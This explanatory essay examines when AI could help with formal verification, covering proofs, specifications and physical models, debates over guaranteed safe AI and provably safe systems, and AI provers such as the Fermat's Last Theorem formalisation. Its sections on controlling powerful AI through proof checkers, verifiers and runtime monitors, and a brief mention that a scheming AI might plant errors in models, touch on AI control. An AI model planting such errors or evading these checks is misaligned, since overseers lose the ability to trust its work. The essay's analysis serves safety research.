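# When can AI help with formal verification? Timelines for automated proofs, specifications and physical models

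## What does formal verification need, and which parts could AI do?

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a mathematical description of the system allows. The system can be a program, a chip, a network protocol or a piece of machinery. Most engineers rely on testing instead, which means running the system on many cases to see whether it misbehaves. If a sorting program passes a thousand tests, it has sorted those thousand lists correctly, while a proof would show that it sorts every list correctly.

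Formal verification arose in the 1980s, and by 2000 chip designers were routinely running automatic provers on their designs, according to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for controlling powerful AI by mathematical proof. Researchers have also verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a stack of cryptographic protocols. Amazon Web Services uses the proof software Lean to prove safety and security properties of Cedar, its access-control system, according to Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation behind Lean, in the magazine Asterisk. But these are exceptions. The proofs are laborious, and the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's "wild guess" in *Prediction* (2025) is that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write them. AI might do some of this work, but how capable it would first have to be is in dispute.

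### A tank, a valve and a short proof

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres. Water enters through a valve at no more than 3 litres a minute. A controller reads the level once a minute and immediately shuts the valve if the reading is 95 litres or more. Can the tank overflow?

To settle this by proof, someone first has to write a formal model: a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings about which people can prove things. Write $x$ for the level at one of the checks. Then the model is:

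- The tank starts empty.
- If $x < 95$, the level stays at or below $x + 3$ until the next check.
- If $x \ge 95$, the level stays at or below $x$ until the next check.

Two assumptions hide in those lines. The gauge reads the true level, and a shut valve lets nothing through.

The specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the only requirement is that the level never goes above 100.

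We can prove that the level is always below 98, and therefore below 100. It is below 98 at the start because the tank is empty. Suppose it is below 98 at some check. If it is below 95, at most 3 litres can enter before the next check, so it stays below 98. If it is 95 or more, the valve shuts and the level cannot rise, so it again stays below 98. The level therefore stays below 98 from each check to the next, for as long as the tank runs.

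An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and preserved by every step, such as "the level is below 98". Choosing a good one takes some thought even here. "The level is below 95" is not an invariant, even though 95 is the number in the controller, because a level of 94 at one check can be 97 at the next. In a real program the right invariant may involve dozens of variables, and finding it often takes most of the effort.

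The model limits the inflow without predicting the water level. "At most 3 litres a minute" covers a trickle, a steady flow and an intermittent one, along with patterns that no real pump would produce. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, which means it allows every behaviour the real system has and possibly others. This makes modelling far easier than prediction, but the bound must be tight enough for the proof. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 6 litres a minute, the model would allow the level to rise from 94.9 to 100.9, and the proof would fail even if the real pump never delivered more than 3.

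For some software, the physical surroundings hardly matter. The requirement on a sorting program concerns only its input and output lists, so the rules of the programming language are a sufficient model. For the tank, we can prove from the controller's code alone that it sends the "shut" signal whenever the reading is 95 or more, but to prove that the floor stays dry, we also need to model the water and the valve. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between requirements on outputs and requirements on outcomes. It calls the formal model a "world model" and proposes letting an AI's outputs take effect only with a proof that they meet a safety specification relative to that model. The paper points out that the model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification.

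Once someone has described the system and the requirement mathematically, the remaining task is to prove a theorem. For this reason, the official Lean textbook does not sharply distinguish verifying mathematics from verifying a system. AI's record in pure mathematics is therefore evidence of how well it could help verify software and machines, at least for the proving step.

### Finding a proof and checking one

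A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If each symbol could only be a 0 or a 1, there would be about a trillion candidate proofs 40 symbols long. But if the prover finds a useful lemma (an intermediate theorem) that splits the proof into two halves of 20 symbols, it only has to search about a million candidates for each half. Tegmark and Omohundro use this arithmetic to argue that AI could speed up the search enormously by breaking proofs into parts the way people do. The prover still has to find the lemma, and guessing good lemmas is a large part of what mathematicians are trained to do.

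Checking a proof needs no such guesswork, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. For Metamath, one of the older proof systems, a 300-line Python program does this in time proportional to the length of the proof. A much larger example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of AI agents needed eleven days to write its 13 million lines, while a machine with 96 processor cores can build the whole proof from scratch, checks included, in just under six hours.

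Because of this gap, an AI prover can be useful even if it is often wrong, since it can keep trying. When people do the checking, bad proofs take up a lot of their time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a prize announced in 1908 for a proof of the theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, and someone had to find the mistake in each. With a mechanical checker, rejecting them would have taken only computing time. Kleppmann argues that it hardly matters if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker's verdicts can also be used to train an AI without a human marker, much as a chess program can be trained on whether it won its games.

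All this depends on the checker being correct, so its designers keep it small. Lean's checker, the "kernel", is a minimal program inside a much larger system. Every finished proof has to pass through it, so if the kernel is sound, it doesn't matter much whether the rest of the system has bugs or the AI that wrote the proof is unreliable or even hostile. The kernel is also simple enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck proofs with it. According to the guide *What is the kernel?*, writing one takes more than an afternoon but is within an amateur's reach. The Fermat proof passed one such independent checker. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same idea to powerful AI with the rule that it may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

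### Who fills in the steps?

Verification tools differ in how much of the proof the user has to supply. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes the proof as code and the software checks it step by step. Lean has plenty of automation, but the user, or the AI, has to decide how the proof proceeds. For the tank, a Lean user would set up the argument from one check to the next, split it into the two cases, and leave the arithmetic to a built-in command.

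With Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, the programmer instead writes the code, the specification and some hints, mainly invariants. The tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to establish that no counterexample exists. For the tank, the programmer would write "the level is below 98" as an invariant, and the solver would very likely complete the proof. Leino (2017), who created Dafny, writes in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* that the user declares the ingredients and the verifier fills in the "proof glue".

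*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on verified code generation, or "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a checked proof that the program meets its specification. One example program searches a sorted list for the position where a target value belongs, so that everything before that position is smaller than the target and everything from there on is at least as large. In Dafny, the proof consists of three invariants and one extra assertion inside a short loop. The Verus version needs more invariants, a line to show that the loop ends, and some conversion between machine integers and mathematical integers. The Lean proof goes through the program case by case, and even cites the rule that if $a \le b$ and $b \le c$ then $a \le c$.

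Dafny is the obvious choice for many programs, but its solver can get stuck. Solvers usually cannot carry out a proof by induction (the "from each check to the next" pattern) unless the programmer sets it up. No algorithm can settle every formula that a user might write, so a solver may also run forever or return "unknown", and then someone has to work out what hint it was missing. Dafny and Verus users also have to trust a large and complicated solver, whereas Lean reduces every proof to steps that a small kernel can check. An AI mostly has to find the right invariant in Dafny and a long sequence of correct moves in Lean.

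### How much help, and from what kind of AI?

Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that major AI support for verification against serious AI threats will come with superintelligence, if it comes at all. The essay distinguishes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts in nearly every field, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at the level of a human expert on any task. Dickson stresses that AGI would resemble an expert and not a superhuman, at least at first.

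The phrase "nearly every field" matters because it excludes systems that surpass humans in only one field. Chess programs have outplayed every human for decades, and nobody calls them superintelligent. A system that proves theorems better than every mathematician but cannot run a chemical plant should not count as superintelligent either. Otherwise no evidence could count against the claim that help comes only with superintelligence, since any system that helped could be called superintelligent.

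Here, AI counts as giving material help when it does work that experts would otherwise have to do, at a cost and quality that change what gets verified. This doesn't require full automation, but it does require more than saving a verification team an hour a week on a project they would have finished anyway.

The reasoning behind this threshold is economic. Kleppmann observes that for most systems the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent. The proof for seL4, a verified operating system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. So a firm that makes tank controllers tests them instead of verifying them. Suppose AI cut the time needed to verify the controller from months of a specialist's work to an afternoon of an engineer's. The firm might then verify it, and that would be material help even if the engineer still had to answer questions along the way. Dickson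 sets a higher bar, AI that is "disruptively helpful", and is aiming at the harder goal of strong guarantees against the gravest AI threats. AI could give material help with a great deal of ordinary engineering and still fall short of that.

The afternoon has to include the time spent reviewing what the AI produced, and this is where proofs, specifications and models come apart.

The checker reviews proofs and rejects any wrong ones, so the engineer never needs to see an AI's wrong proof about the tank.

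A specification has no such check. Suppose the AI writes "the valve shuts whenever the reading is 95 or more" where the engineer wanted "the tank never overflows". The controller meets the weaker statement, so the proof succeeds and the checker accepts it. The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and only a person who knows what the tank is for can judge the second. Autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary technical text into a formal language, could produce the draft, but somebody must still check that it says what the engineer meant. That takes a minute for one line about a tank. Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable in software generally, and that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of the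 specification, with AGI assisting.

Even a careful reader can miss errors in a model, because these errors don't show in the text. If a plumber fits a larger pump, or the gauge sticks at 90, the model is false but the proof about it is still valid. To find the error, someone has to measure the inflow or test the gauge. An AI can read every manual for the pump and still not know which pump is in the basement. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with theorem proving, but places the greatest difficulties earlier, in modelling and specification. Whether AI short of superintelligence can help significantly is therefore a separate question for proofs, specifications and models.

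## Why might the help come only with superintelligence?

Dickson's essay replies to two proposals for controlling powerful AI with mathematical proof: the manifesto by Tegmark and Omohundro and the guaranteed safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. Both leave most of the work to AI, because people could never do enough of it by hand. If only a superintelligent AI can do that work, the system they are meant to control would exist before the tools for controlling it.

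### Two plans that rely on AI labour

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that someone will try to misuse AI. Anyone can download an open AI model and retrain it to do harm, so they think that training models to behave well is valuable but can't be enough. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrites them as "proof-carrying code", which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. A global industry standard would then require powerful hardware to run only this kind of code.

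Nobody would deploy the neural network that made the discovery. Networks learn well because a training program can repeatedly adjust their parameters slightly to reduce the error. That advantage ends with training, and Tegmark and Omohundro see no reason why conventional software, which would be far easier to prove things about, couldn't then do the same job about as efficiently.

They illustrate the plan with an example in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and try to get it made. The design software produces only designs that are provably safe for humans, the data centre's chips run only certified AI programs, and the DNA synthesis machine won't start without a proof of safety. Nearly everyone who has argued about the plan since has used the DNA machine as the test case.

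They list four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they judged that machine learning was already better than people at discovering algorithms for many tasks. They considered writing the code and proving it correct the two really hard steps. Dickson places the difficulty almost entirely in the other steps.

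The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues is broader and requires less certainty. The verifier, which checks the AI's output, can provide a bound on the probability of harm instead of an all-or-nothing proof. They grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give. The scale for world models runs from no model, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models proven faithful to the laws of physics. While the system runs, a monitor compares the world with the model, and a simpler backup takes over if they don't match.

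A "world model" can be almost anything in this framework, so whether AI can help with modelling depends on the model. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from the programming language C to Rust. The model there consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, which engineers already write. Another example is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. That model has to cover the climate's response to each intervention, and nobody can write such a model.

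Dalrymple and colleagues use Anthropic's AI safety levels, which rank systems by how dangerous they could be, and take level 4 and above to mean roughly human-level intelligence or more. They think an AI below that level might automate much of the work of verification at near-expert skill. It could train only on mathematics and computer science and act only by sending steps to a theorem prover, so it would learn little about the outside world. They also suggest that language models write world models as programs, though they expect accuracy to be a main difficulty. For specifications, they say AI could propose drafts, criticise them, and look for cases where two drafts disagree. They don't say when AI could help with world models or specifications, or what level it would need to reach.

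### What Tegmark and Omohundro concede

The plan to replace neural networks with proof-carrying code needs a system that can turn what the networks have learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the human brain is as opaque as a neural network, yet a physicist can write down how objects fall in a form that a computer can use. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an AI may need to reach at least AGI level before it can convert all of its own knowledge into code. The plan might then work only after somebody has built AGI, which some researchers think will be too late.

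Dickson quotes this passage as an admission about formal modelling, words he inserts in brackets where the original has only "this". The substitution is partly fair, since writing down the law of gravity is making a formal model. But the original is about an AI writing out everything it knows, which is much harder than modelling one tank or one chip. The passage also covers only one of the paper's two strategies. The other is to give a second AI full access to the first one's network and have it work out what the network has learned. This is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do. Tegmark and Omohundro do not say it requires AGI, though they expect the big gains to come once "powerful" AIs take it up.

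An AI may never be able to write out everything it knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectures that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. Cats can't code at all, people can code a modest fraction of what they know, and an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at it.

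If the conjecture is right, some knowledge comes out early and more comes out with each generation of AI, with no threshold at AGI or anywhere else. But the largest returns would come closest to superintelligence, which is roughly what worries Dickson. Tegmark gives no measurement of how the share has grown so far.

### Dickson's argument

Set out in steps, the argument from August 2024 runs:

1. Many of the greatest difficulties in formal verification lie in modelling and specification.
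2. There is good evidence that AI will help with proofs, but much less that it will be disruptively helpful with modelling or specification.
3. AGI would at first only match human experts, who have already put millions of hours into these problems without coming close to solving them.
4. Many of the significant AI threats are already here or will arrive very soon.
5. So major AI support for verification against those threats will come with superintelligence, "if it comes at all", and by then it will be too late.

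Dickson bases his estimate of when help will come on his claim about experts, which sets him apart from people who merely think that modelling is hard. He has in mind the hours that experts have spent on basic physics, biological modelling, brain scanning and proof systems. If all that work left the problem unsolved, he sees no reason to expect that several orders of magnitude more experts would solve it soon, even if the new ones were machines. The nearness of the threats doesn't affect his estimate of when help will come, but it does mean that late help would be useless.

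His targets are very ambitious. He wants to see AI produce a complete set of rules for physics that a computer could run, or help gather enough data to model human biology in full. AI had shown no sign of doing either in 2024, but that is little evidence about whether it could draft a model of a pump.

Dickson also argues that the guarantee must be nearly certain for the worst threats. A reader objected that the guaranteed safe AI framework asks for a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that for these threats the bound has to be close to zero anyway, since a DNA machine that makes a pathogen one time in a hundred isn't much use. He added that even a 50% guarantee would probably take nearly as much modelling as a near-certain one. This is plausible for the effect of a virus on a human body, where leaving out one mechanism could ruin the prediction,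 but less so for machinery, where engineers can often make up for a crude model with a wider safety margin.

More recent work does support Dickson on specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies of formal verification for plans made by language-model agents. It finds that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually follow the formal language's rules but often miss the intended meaning, so proofs based on them may give false assurance. The studies date back to 2022, and the older ones used much weaker models than today's. On modelling, the Singapore Consensus lists several kinds of world model with formal guarantees and says they are still hard to build.

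### Two engineers who share the doubt

A hardware engineer who commented under Dickson's essay reached the same view from the history of chip design. Chips should be an easy case because, ignoring electrical and thermal noise, designers only have to deal with ones and zeros, and they have every incentive to make their designs easy to test. Yet they can formally verify only the smaller parts of a chip and must rely on simulation for the whole. The engineer cites a 2023 proof that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly, which took seven and a half hours of computing even after the researchers had split the problem into pieces. The engineer expects AI to improve safety testing, but doubts that it will help prove advanced AI correct before superintelligence arrives.

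Omohundro replied that the tools behind such results mostly search through a circuit's possible states and don't use higher mathematics. The people who designed the whole chip presumably had reasons to think it would work, and an AI that could follow those reasons might turn them into a proof. Another commenter pointed out that the seven and a half hours are needed only once. The division circuit is weak evidence about what verification tools can do with an AI that reasons, though it is good evidence of what they could do without one in 2023.

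The other sceptic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library with about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports using formal verification alongside other methods but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. One of his complaints is that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle. That is true, but neither proposal depends on verifying the network itself, since Tegmark and Omohundro would discard it and Dalrymple and colleagues would check its outputs.

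A more serious objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. For the DNA machine, proving that a sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much of our own RNA does.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would hold off on generally capable AI and build verified tools instead, as some hope. Explicit software would perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot. On this view, AI may well help produce verified software, which Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours, but it would do so alongside unverified AI that is at least as capable.

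### Assistants, auditors and easier designs

The fullest reply on timing is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, published around the start of 2025. Ammann accepts that people would have to produce formal models and specifications much faster than they ever have, and expects AI to make up much of the difference. A modelling assistant would draft part of a model when asked, suggest changes to an existing one, and look for consequences that would surprise the person writing it. For example, an engineer who sees that the model lets a tank fill while its valve is shut will know something is wrong.

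Programmers already had assistants of this kind for ordinary code, and Ammann thinks a version for mathematical models isn't a big step. An early example was WorldCoder, a research system in which a language model writes a program that describes its surroundings. People would still audit the mathematical models, because AI makes mistakes and a scheming AI might plant errors on purpose. Ammann also denies that AI with these skills would have to come with runaway progress, since AI systems had already shown similar skills and no runaway progress had followed.

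The analogy with code is the weak point. A programmer can run an assistant's code and see within seconds whether it fails, whereas testing a model of a pump requires a real pump. Programming assistants were also trained on an enormous amount of existing code, and far fewer formal models of machines exist. Ammann does say that the approach needs more data. These differences are reasons to expect modelling assistants later than coding assistants, but neither suggests that modelling assistants require superintelligence.

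Ammann's claim is also narrower than the one Dickson attacks. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI suits fields with well-established science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not yet able to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The help therefore has to arrive before AI gains that ability, which may happen well after the first serious threats.

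In a comment under the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware and complained that its advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether it is feasible, but about near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose a bet over it. Another commenter thought the label unfair because the framework was less than a year old.

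The complaint has some merit. A method that works for power grids may be very useful, but that doesn't mean it can contain a general-purpose AI.

The people funding this work have since bet that the help will come early. ARIA, a British government research agency, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop "to come online soon by default". Ammann, who was running the programme by May 2026, reports in *Safeguarded AI* moving the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. People would still audit the specifications and assumptions, because any remaining error would be concentrated there. These decisions show what well-informed people expect,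 but those people are also committed to the approach, and their expectations don't demonstrate that AI can help model a system as complex as a power grid.

Omohundro replies that we can choose what to build. No general method can verify every program, but engineers don't need one if they design each system so that a proof is possible. In the tank example, with the shut-off at 95 litres, the proof failed if the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 6 litres a minute. If they move the shut-off to 90, the same crude bound is enough, because a level below 90 can't pass 96 before the next check. The owner loses a few litres of capacity but no longer needs a better model of the pump.

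He treats the DNA machine the same way. In a comment under Ammann's reply, he says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else, which requires secure hardware and no new microbiology. But their manifesto also described design software that would produce only what was provably safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues include an AI that checks a sequence's risk of harmful applications. So Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds did not invent the harder version, in which the system itself works out what is safe. With a list, the board would still have to judge the biology, which could take a long time for a new sequence.

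### What could ten thousand experts do?

We can test Dickson's claim about experts with arithmetic. A million person-hours is about 500 years of full-time work for one person. Ten thousand AI agents working at a human expert's pace would do that work in 100 hours, or just over four days, so AGI would be more than enough if labour were all that was missing.

But the work has to be divisible, and some of it is waiting: for cells to grow, for a pump to wear out, or for a person to read a specification. Let $s$ be the share of a project's time that AI can't speed up, and suppose that AI does everything else $k$ times faster. The overall speed-up is

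$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

which is never more than $1/s$, however large $k$ is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If $s = 0.2$ and $k = 100$, the project goes about 4.8 times faster. The table shows what happens to a ten-year project for three values of $s$, with $k = 100$ throughout. The figures are illustrative, not measurements.

| Share that AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up | A ten-year project takes |
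|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 times | under 4 months |
| 0.2 | 4.8 times | about 2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | about 8 years |

The effect of adding experts therefore depends on $s$. Cutting a ten-year project to two years would be disruptive by most standards, so Dickson's argument holds for projects of that size only if $s$ is well above 0.2. For very large projects, even a fivefold speed-up would be too small to help, since a thousand years of microbiology would still take about two centuries.

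The share $s$ also differs between the parts of verification. It should be small for proofs, since a computer checks them. For specifications, it includes the time people spend reading them, so the human auditing that Ammann insists on limits the speed-up. For a physical model, it includes the time needed for measurements, which may be an afternoon for a water tank and decades for the long-term effects of a virus. Omohundro in effect advises choosing designs for which $s$ is small.

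The hours that experts have already spent are weaker evidence than they seem, because most physicists and biologists were trying to find out how the world works, and few were writing formal models of it. Where the science is settled but nobody has formalised it, the lack of formal models mainly shows that experts were working on something else. Dickson's point still holds where the science is missing, as with much of human biology.

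If a project is slow because its experiments are slow, a superintelligence would also have to wait for them, although it might choose better experiments and need fewer. If the project is slow only because it lacks labour, AGI can supply that labour. Help comes only with superintelligence when the project needs an insight that no realistic number of experts would find. Such problems may exist, but the millions of hours already spent don't show that modelling and specification are among them.

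### What evidence would decide it?

People could test the claim that modelling and specification are harder than proof by recording how many hours each takes in projects where AI writes the proofs. They would have to look at the absolute number of hours rather than each part's share, because as proofs take less time, the other parts will take up a growing share of the work even if they are getting faster too.

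The claim that AI has shown little ability in modelling and specification describes AI in 2024 and could become outdated. To test it for specifications, someone has to check whether experts can correct an AI's draft faster than they can write one from scratch, without letting more errors through. To test it for models, someone has to compare an AI's model of a real machine with measurements the AI hasn't seen.

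AGI is defined here as equal to a human expert, but whether thousands of fast copies would achieve little has to be tested. The test would be to break down the time spent on real modelling projects into thinking, measuring and waiting for approval. If most of it went to thinking that could be divided among the copies, Dickson's main reason for pointing to superintelligence would no longer hold.

How soon the threats arrive is also a factual question, but evidence about verification can't settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect the two by arguing that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate enough models must be possible. This may be true, but it only shows that such models can exist by the time a dangerous AI does, not that people will have them any earlier.

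Experiments can't settle how strong a guarantee must be to count as major help. Dickson wants near-certainty against the worst threats, while Ammann would welcome a verified power grid.

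## Can AI write machine-checked proofs in mathematics?

Yes, AI can write machine-checked proofs of some of the hardest theorems known. In 2026, AI systems did so for Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups and the Riemann hypothesis. People had already proved the first two on paper, but the Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI was likely to help with proofs, so these results don't contradict his essay, but they let us check what kind of AI was needed.

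### A model, a checker and a lot of retries

An AI prover is essentially a loop between a language model and a proof checker. Take the water tank again. The main step in its proof was that a level below 98 at one check stays below 98 until the next. If $x$ is the level at one check and $y$ is a level at any time up to the next one, the step looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem stays_below (x y : ℝ) (h : x < 98)
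    (low : x < 95 → y ≤ x + 3)
    (high : 95 ≤ x → y ≤ x) : y < 98 := by
```

The brackets hold the assumptions, and the claim to prove is `y < 98`. A model might begin by trying `linarith`, a command that combines known inequalities to get new ones. This fails, because `linarith` can't use the two "if" assumptions until the proof establishes which of them applies. Lean returns an error message that lists the known facts and the remaining goal. The model reads the message and tries again, this time splitting the proof into two cases:

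```lean
  rcases lt_or_ge x 95 with c | c
  · linarith [low c]
  · linarith [high c]
```

Lean accepts this version. For a harder theorem, the model may repeat the loop many times, searching Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics, for results it can reuse.

Developers can also use the checker's results to train the model. In AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, a neural network suggests proof steps and a search program tries combinations of them. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest similar steps. This training requires a huge number of formal problems, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Bad translations did little harm, because the network could still practise on a statement that differed from the intended one. An engineer who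 wants to verify a particular machine, however, needs the formal statement to match the intended one.

Later systems rely less on specially trained networks. *Ax-Prover* (Del Tredici, McCarran and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several agents, which are general-purpose language models that can use Lean's tools and act over many steps. They work on problems in quantum physics as well as mathematics. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) also builds software around a general model, because language models reason well about mathematics in ordinary language but struggle to write proofs that Lean accepts. Provers of this kind can improve whenever general models do, without a separate research effort.

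The agents need a way to share the work on long proofs. A common solution is a graph in which each node is a statement linked to the lemmas its proof uses. One agent can prove a theorem assuming its lemmas hold, while other agents work on them. Once an agent proves the last open lemma, everything that depends on it is proved too.

AI can write proofs at scale only because a checker catches the errors. Suppose a model's proof of a lemma is right 99% of the time, and a theorem needs 29,500 lemmas. If nobody checks the proofs and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{29500}$, or less than 1 in $10^{128}$. A checker rejects about 300 of the first attempts, and the model redoes them.

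Retrying a proof doesn't help if the lemma is false. An agent could work for days on it, and other agents might meanwhile build on it. A large project therefore benefits from reviewing each statement before anyone tries to prove it.

### From school problems to research theorems

Progress on the early tests was fast. Researchers reported in early 2025 that scores on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal problems taken mostly from school mathematics competitions, had risen from about 26% to about 63% within a year. AlphaProof had by then solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

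AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, then attempted the December 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. According to Axiom, it solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. On the first problem, it used 7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) over 110 minutes and produced a 652-line proof containing 23 theorems.

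Problems that are relatively easy for people can be hard in Lean. In a commentary on these proofs, Axiom (2026) notes that calculus problems tend to be the most approachable in the Putnam but can be painful to formalise. This matters for physical models, which often consist of differential equations.

Costs have fallen as well. Aleph, a prover from the company Logical Intelligence, had solved 637 of 672 past Putnam problems by late December 2025, when the previous best was 462 out of 660. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* gives an average of about $54 and five hours per problem for its latest batch of 137. Ten months later, four models were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), and the cheapest of those listed, Claude Sonnet 5.5, needed 56 cents and under six minutes per problem. The prices aren't directly comparable, because ProofBench isn't made up of Putnam problems. Epoch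 AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes ProofBench's problems as advanced-undergraduate or graduate level. Each comes with an expert-vetted Lean statement, which the models get up to 40 turns to prove.

A test on which several models score 100% can't measure further progress. The Lean AI formalization leaderboard uses harder theorems, most of which people have already proved on paper. Its organisers hoped that the public models available at launch would be unable to solve most of the problems. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By 23 November, Axiom's prover led with 264. Its solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled only in 2025.

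Part of that rise may come from new problems, since the organisers keep adding them. The companies also submit their own solutions, so the board records which problems a system has solved at least once, but not how often it failed or how much it spent. The ranking is also unfair to Aristotle, another AI prover, because one organiser usually dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

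### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. It relies on a large literature, and formalising it meant formalising most of that literature too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project to do this since 2024. He has five years of funding and promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s.

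Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic still traces about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, to these attempts.

The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had built with collaborators at Columbia University. It gave the agents a shared graph of statements, so each could see which lemmas were still open. It stored statements and proofs in separate files, which let Lean check a proof against the statements of its lemmas without loading all their proofs. This saved a lot of computing time. The platform also kept a plain-language description of every statement, so agents could search for a lemma before proving it again.

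The failed attempts suggest that a strong model alone was not enough, but it is unclear how much of the success was due to the platform, Prove2Me. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind it, says the environment in which agents work matters as much as the models. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the same model failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it, with nothing else changed. But Anthropic doesn't state in its account that the model stayed the same, and the successful run also used a new harness, the software that runs and coordinates the agents.

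The successful run began on 7 August 2026 with dozens of Claude agents. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They proved the last open statement at about ten in the evening on 17 August, and the rest of the proof was complete within seconds. In total, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them.

The agents wrote the statements themselves and usually reviewed one another's before starting a proof. Anthropic published a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and it includes plenty of their mistakes. On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished that whole branch of the proof in under three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had reasoned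 about but not computed.

The agents also tended to overestimate how long the work would take. They estimated that one step would take "weeks", but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

The only mathematics people wrote for this run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes commented on priorities, and Peng once told the agents to get Mazur's theorem done soon. But the agents drew on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human formalisation. Buzzard says the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and the other formalisation had already dealt with the smaller ones.

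Anthropic used a general-purpose research model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and the model produced about six billion tokens of output. The Next Web calculates that this would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, or about $10 per theorem. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody billed Anthropic for its own model, and it excludes the tokens that the agents read. Buzzard's grant is £1 million, but besides the proof, he has promised to add basic number theory to Mathlib and write a guide through the modern proof for human readers.

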